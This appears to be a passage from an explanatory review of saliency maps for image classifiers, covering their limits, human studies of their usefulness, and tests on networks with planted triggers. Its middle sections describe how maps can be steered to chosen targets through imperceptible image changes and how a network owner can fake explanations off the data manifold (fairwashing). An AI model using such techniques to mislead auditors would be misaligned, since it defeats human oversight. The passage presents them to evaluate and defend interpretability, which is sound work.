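A single query can miss an effect elsewhere in the range, so queries can guarantee detection only if there is a limit on how fast the target can change. Suppose the target changes by at most 1 per unit of x, and we want to know whether it moves by 0.01 or more as x rises by up to 0.05. Five evenly spaced queries will always detect such a move. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that when ten pixels can all vary together, under the same limits, about 20,000 random queries detect a dependence with a probability above 90% and no false positives.

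Many practical questions are simpler. Finding out whether erasing a watermark changes a logit takes two queries, one with the watermark and one without. An occlusion score measures such a change for one region and one filling, so the theorem doesn't count against it. The score doesn't show what would happen with a different filling.

Ranking features by how much they matter in general, rather than to one particular network, raises a different problem. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete at once. If all cars show both a wheel and a number plate, as in the retraining example, two equally accurate networks may rely on different ones, so a ranking that puts the wheel first for both is wrong about one of them. Leaving the two unranked avoids the error, but the ranking is then incomplete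 because it doesn't cover every pair. A map of one particular network avoids this problem, but it may no longer hold after the network is retrained.

### Changing the map but not the prediction

Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, altered photographs so slightly that people could hardly see it, yet the maps changed into ones the researchers had chosen. Their program searches for an image x̃ that minimises

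‖h(x̃) − h_t‖² + γ·‖g(x̃) − g(x)‖²,

where h is the saliency map, h_t is the desired map, g is the network's output, x is the original image, and γ sets how strongly to penalise changes in the output. The search uses gradient descent, which needs the gradient of the map itself. ReLU has a second derivative of zero almost everywhere, so the program replaces it with a smooth approximation during the search and then tests the result on the original network.

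They tested six methods on VGG-16, including gradients, integrated gradients and LRP, altering 100 images for each method so that the maps would match chosen targets. The network's classification of every image stayed the same, and the new maps closely resembled the targets. In one example, a photograph of a dog received the map of a cat. Earlier work by Amirata Ghorbani and colleagues had shown that tiny changes to an image can disrupt its map, but had not steered the map towards a chosen picture.

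The worked network has the same weakness. The inputs (3, 1.99) and (3.02, 2.01) both give y = −1.97, but their gradients are (1, −3) and (1, 1). The set of inputs with this output bends sharply between the two points. Dombrowski and colleagues proved that the curvature of such a set limits how far a gradient map can change between nearby inputs in the set.

Their defence replaces each ReLU with softplus, (1/β)·log(1 + exp(βz)), and computes the map from this smoother network. A small β rounds off the bend at zero. With β = 1, the maps of the two inputs above become almost identical, (0.48, −0.46) and (0.48, −0.44), but neither is the gradient of the actual network. In their tests, smoothing recovered the original maps from manipulated images, and SmoothGrad had a similar effect but needed more computation. An attacker who knows about the smoothing can target the smoothed map directly, though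 this is considerably harder.

Someone who controls the network can change its maps without changing the images. *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (2020) bases this on the fact that real data fill only a thin surface within the space of possible inputs. Two networks can give the same outputs everywhere on that surface and still have very different slopes at right angles to it.

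Suppose, for example, that x1 is always x2 + 2 in real data, as it is in (3, 1). Subtracting 3(x1 − x2 − 2) from y then leaves the output unchanged for every real input. But the gradient at (3, 1) changes from (1, −3) to (−2, 0), so x2 now appears irrelevant. The occlusion map also changes, from (1, −3) to (−8, 0), because covering one input creates data that break the rule.

Slopes along the surface cannot change without changing the outputs. In both versions of the network, raising x1 and x2 together lowers y by 2 per unit. Keeping only the part of the gradient that lies along the surface gives (−1, −1) for both, which removes the manipulation. For photographs, this defence requires a good estimate of the surface, which is hard to obtain. Taking their own photographs protects auditors against altered images but not against an altered network.

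### Finding a cue that nobody has pointed out

In the husky task, participants could learn the cue from pictures that plainly showed it. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, examined whether maps expose a cue the user does not know about. They trained networks to assess bone age from hand X-rays, detect arthritis in knee X-rays and name dog breeds. In some of the training sets, all images of one class had a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background.

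They classed a network as relying on the cue if adding it to images of other classes moved more than 85% of them to the cue's class. In a normal network, the figure had to be below 10%. They then compared maps of tagged images with a picture that marks only the tag, where a similarity of 1 is a perfect match:

| Method | Hand X-rays: network uses the tag | Hand X-rays: network ignores it | Dogs: network uses the tag | Dogs: network ignores it |
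|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

The maps marked the tag whether or not the network used it. On the dog pictures, the two cases were nearly indistinguishable, and the gradient maps matched the tag slightly better for the network that ignored it. A bright tag is therefore a reason to remove the tag and measure the logit again, not proof that the network relies on it. None of the methods reliably revealed the blurred background.

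A map also cannot mark a cue that is missing from the image. Adebayo and colleagues compared the maps of faulty and normal networks on images without the tag and found no conclusive sign of the fault.

They also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, to rate whether they would recommend a dog classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The median rating for a classifier that relied on a planted cue was 4 without explanations and 3 with SmoothGrad maps, whether or not participants knew which cues to look for. A normal classifier with SmoothGrad maps had a median of 4, so the maps made people somewhat more cautious about the faulty classifier, but not enough to reject it. The only group to reject it, with a median of 2, knew of the possible cues and used TCAV, a method that measures how strongly a concept chosen by the user affects a class.

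*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes part of this conclusion, arguing that some explanations can help to detect unknown cues. It proposes a score for comparing how well different types of explanation do this. But even if a map contains traces of a cue, it helps users only if they can recognise the traces.

### Judging whether a prediction is right

Maps are also used to help people decide when to trust a network. *HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) tested four types of explanation for this purpose, including Grad-CAM, in 19 studies with a total of 950 participants. In one task, participants saw a picture of a bird with the Grad-CAM map for the predicted species and judged whether the prediction was correct. They accepted 72% of the correct predictions but also 67% of the wrong ones. On ImageNet photographs, the figures were 71% and 55%.

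In a harder task, participants saw maps for four possible classes and picked the class they thought was correct. The classes had no names, so participants had to rely on the maps. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

| Task with Grad-CAM maps | Network was right | Network was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Birds: pick the correct class | 71% | 26% |
| Birds: pick the class the network predicted | 69% | 54% |
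| ImageNet: pick the correct class | 51% | 30% |
| ImageNet: pick the class the network predicted | 48% | 36% |

For birds, the maps helped people identify the correct class only when the network's prediction was correct. When the prediction was wrong, people still recognised it about half of the time, so the maps carried some information about it. But they did not reveal that the prediction was wrong, which a user who relies on it needs to know.

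How well a map located the object had little or no relation to participants' confidence or choices. Participants still valued explanations. They wanted a model without them to be 6 to 11 percentage points more accurate before they would switch to it, depending on how risky the application was. Most participants were not experts, and Kim and colleagues point out that bird specialists might use the maps differently.

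A trial with doctors gave more encouraging results for AI assistance, but it does not isolate the effect of maps. *Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans* (Yesil, 2026) describes a study from *The Lancet Digital Health* in which 50 radiologists and 75 less experienced clinicians looked for bleeding in head scans. They worked without AI, with AI predictions alone, or with predictions and annotated scans. The AI's advice was correct in 80% of cases. Correct advice with annotations multiplied the odds of a correct diagnosis by 1.84, compared with no AI.

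That comparison measures the benefit of the prediction and any benefit of the annotations together. Participants rated the annotated predictions as slightly more useful than plain ones, but ratings don't measure accuracy. Yesil does not specify whether the annotations were saliency maps or, for example, outlines from a system trained to locate bleeding. The trial therefore supports using annotated AI advice, but not saliency maps in particular.

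### Finding planted triggers

In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) tested maps on faults with a known location. They trained a ResNet-50 and a VGG-19 to give a particular wrong answer whenever a small picture (64 by 64 pixels) appeared in a photograph (224 by 224). A smiley face, for example, made the ResNet-50 answer "bullfrog" in 96% of cases.

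They made maps of 100 photographs containing such triggers with 16 methods and measured the correlation between each map and the trigger's outline. Only occlusion consistently beat an edge detector, which does not use the network. Plain gradients, LIME, estimated Shapley values and two other methods that alter the input beat it slightly on average.

This is a poor result for a fault with such a strong effect, but the measure is strict. A map that marked only the smiley's mouth would score low even if the mouth alone triggered the answer, though a person could still find the trigger from it. Casper and colleagues had no people judge these maps. They note that occlusion tends to work poorly on very small features, very large ones and combinations of several, so its success with compact patches may not carry over to other faults.

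The test also supplied photographs that already contained the trigger. Someone who has no such photograph cannot find the trigger with any saliency map. Methods that synthesise images can search for the trigger without such a photograph, but they also had limited success. When 100 people per method tried to pick the trigger from eight options using synthesised images, they were right no more than half of the time with any single method.

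### From input maps to internal units

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research for AI safety, recommend maps for triage (deciding which cases deserve a closer look), debugging and initial audits. They consider maps insufficient on their own for explaining the internal computation, because a map can identify influential pixels without showing how the network represents them or uses them in later layers. They also cite disagreement between methods and failures in randomisation tests.

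The studies above largely support this position. Maps helped people discover that a classifier relied on snow, but did not help them notice that a bird classifier had made a mistake. Using a map for debugging is less risky than accepting it as an explanation without a test, because a false alarm in debugging leads only to a further test, such as removing a suspicious tag.

Barez and colleagues add that when researchers apply the same methods to internal representations, the methods begin to overlap with mechanistic interpretability, the study of a network's internal mechanisms. CODEC and CaFE, for example, map what drives a hidden unit or acts through it. Such maps divide a long computation into shorter pieces, but each map still shows only where the unit's evidence is.

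Suppose a network recognises stop signs with one unit for red surfaces and another for octagons. On a photograph of a stop sign, the maps of both units cover the sign, so neither they nor the map of the "stop sign" logit separates colour from shape. On a photograph of a red door, only the unit for red surfaces is active, and its map confirms that the door is the cause. Switching off that unit then shows how much the "stop sign" logit depends on it. Explaining how the network recognises stop signs therefore takes a combination of maps, activations on different images and changes to the network. By Barez and colleagues' standard, a mechanistic claim needs an intervention such as switching off a unit, because a map alone does not show what would happen if the unit behaved differently.

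The theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues also applies to hidden units, since a unit deep in a network can be as complicated a function of the input as a logit. Units near the input are easier to explain. For example, h1 equals x1 − x2 while it is active, and for a linear function, contributions show the effect of changing each input. A deep unit is also a simpler function of the layer just below it than of the pixels, but the units in that layer then need to be explained too, and the number of maps grows quickly.

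Results from synthesised images give reason for caution about single units. Casper and colleagues selected the ten neurons in the next-to-last layer that most increased the logit of the trigger's class and synthesised images for each. These images were less useful to people trying to identify triggers than images made for the logit itself. Casper and colleagues suggest that the network recognises a trigger through a pattern across many neurons, and that inspecting neurons individually reveals features unrelated to the trigger. If so, maps of individual neurons could have the same problem, and directions or SAE latents may be better targets.

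Interventions also have limits. Barez and colleagues note that an analysis may find only one of several mechanisms that jointly produce a behaviour. When a unit is switched off, other parts of the network can compensate, so an unchanged logit does not prove that the unit played no part in the original prediction.
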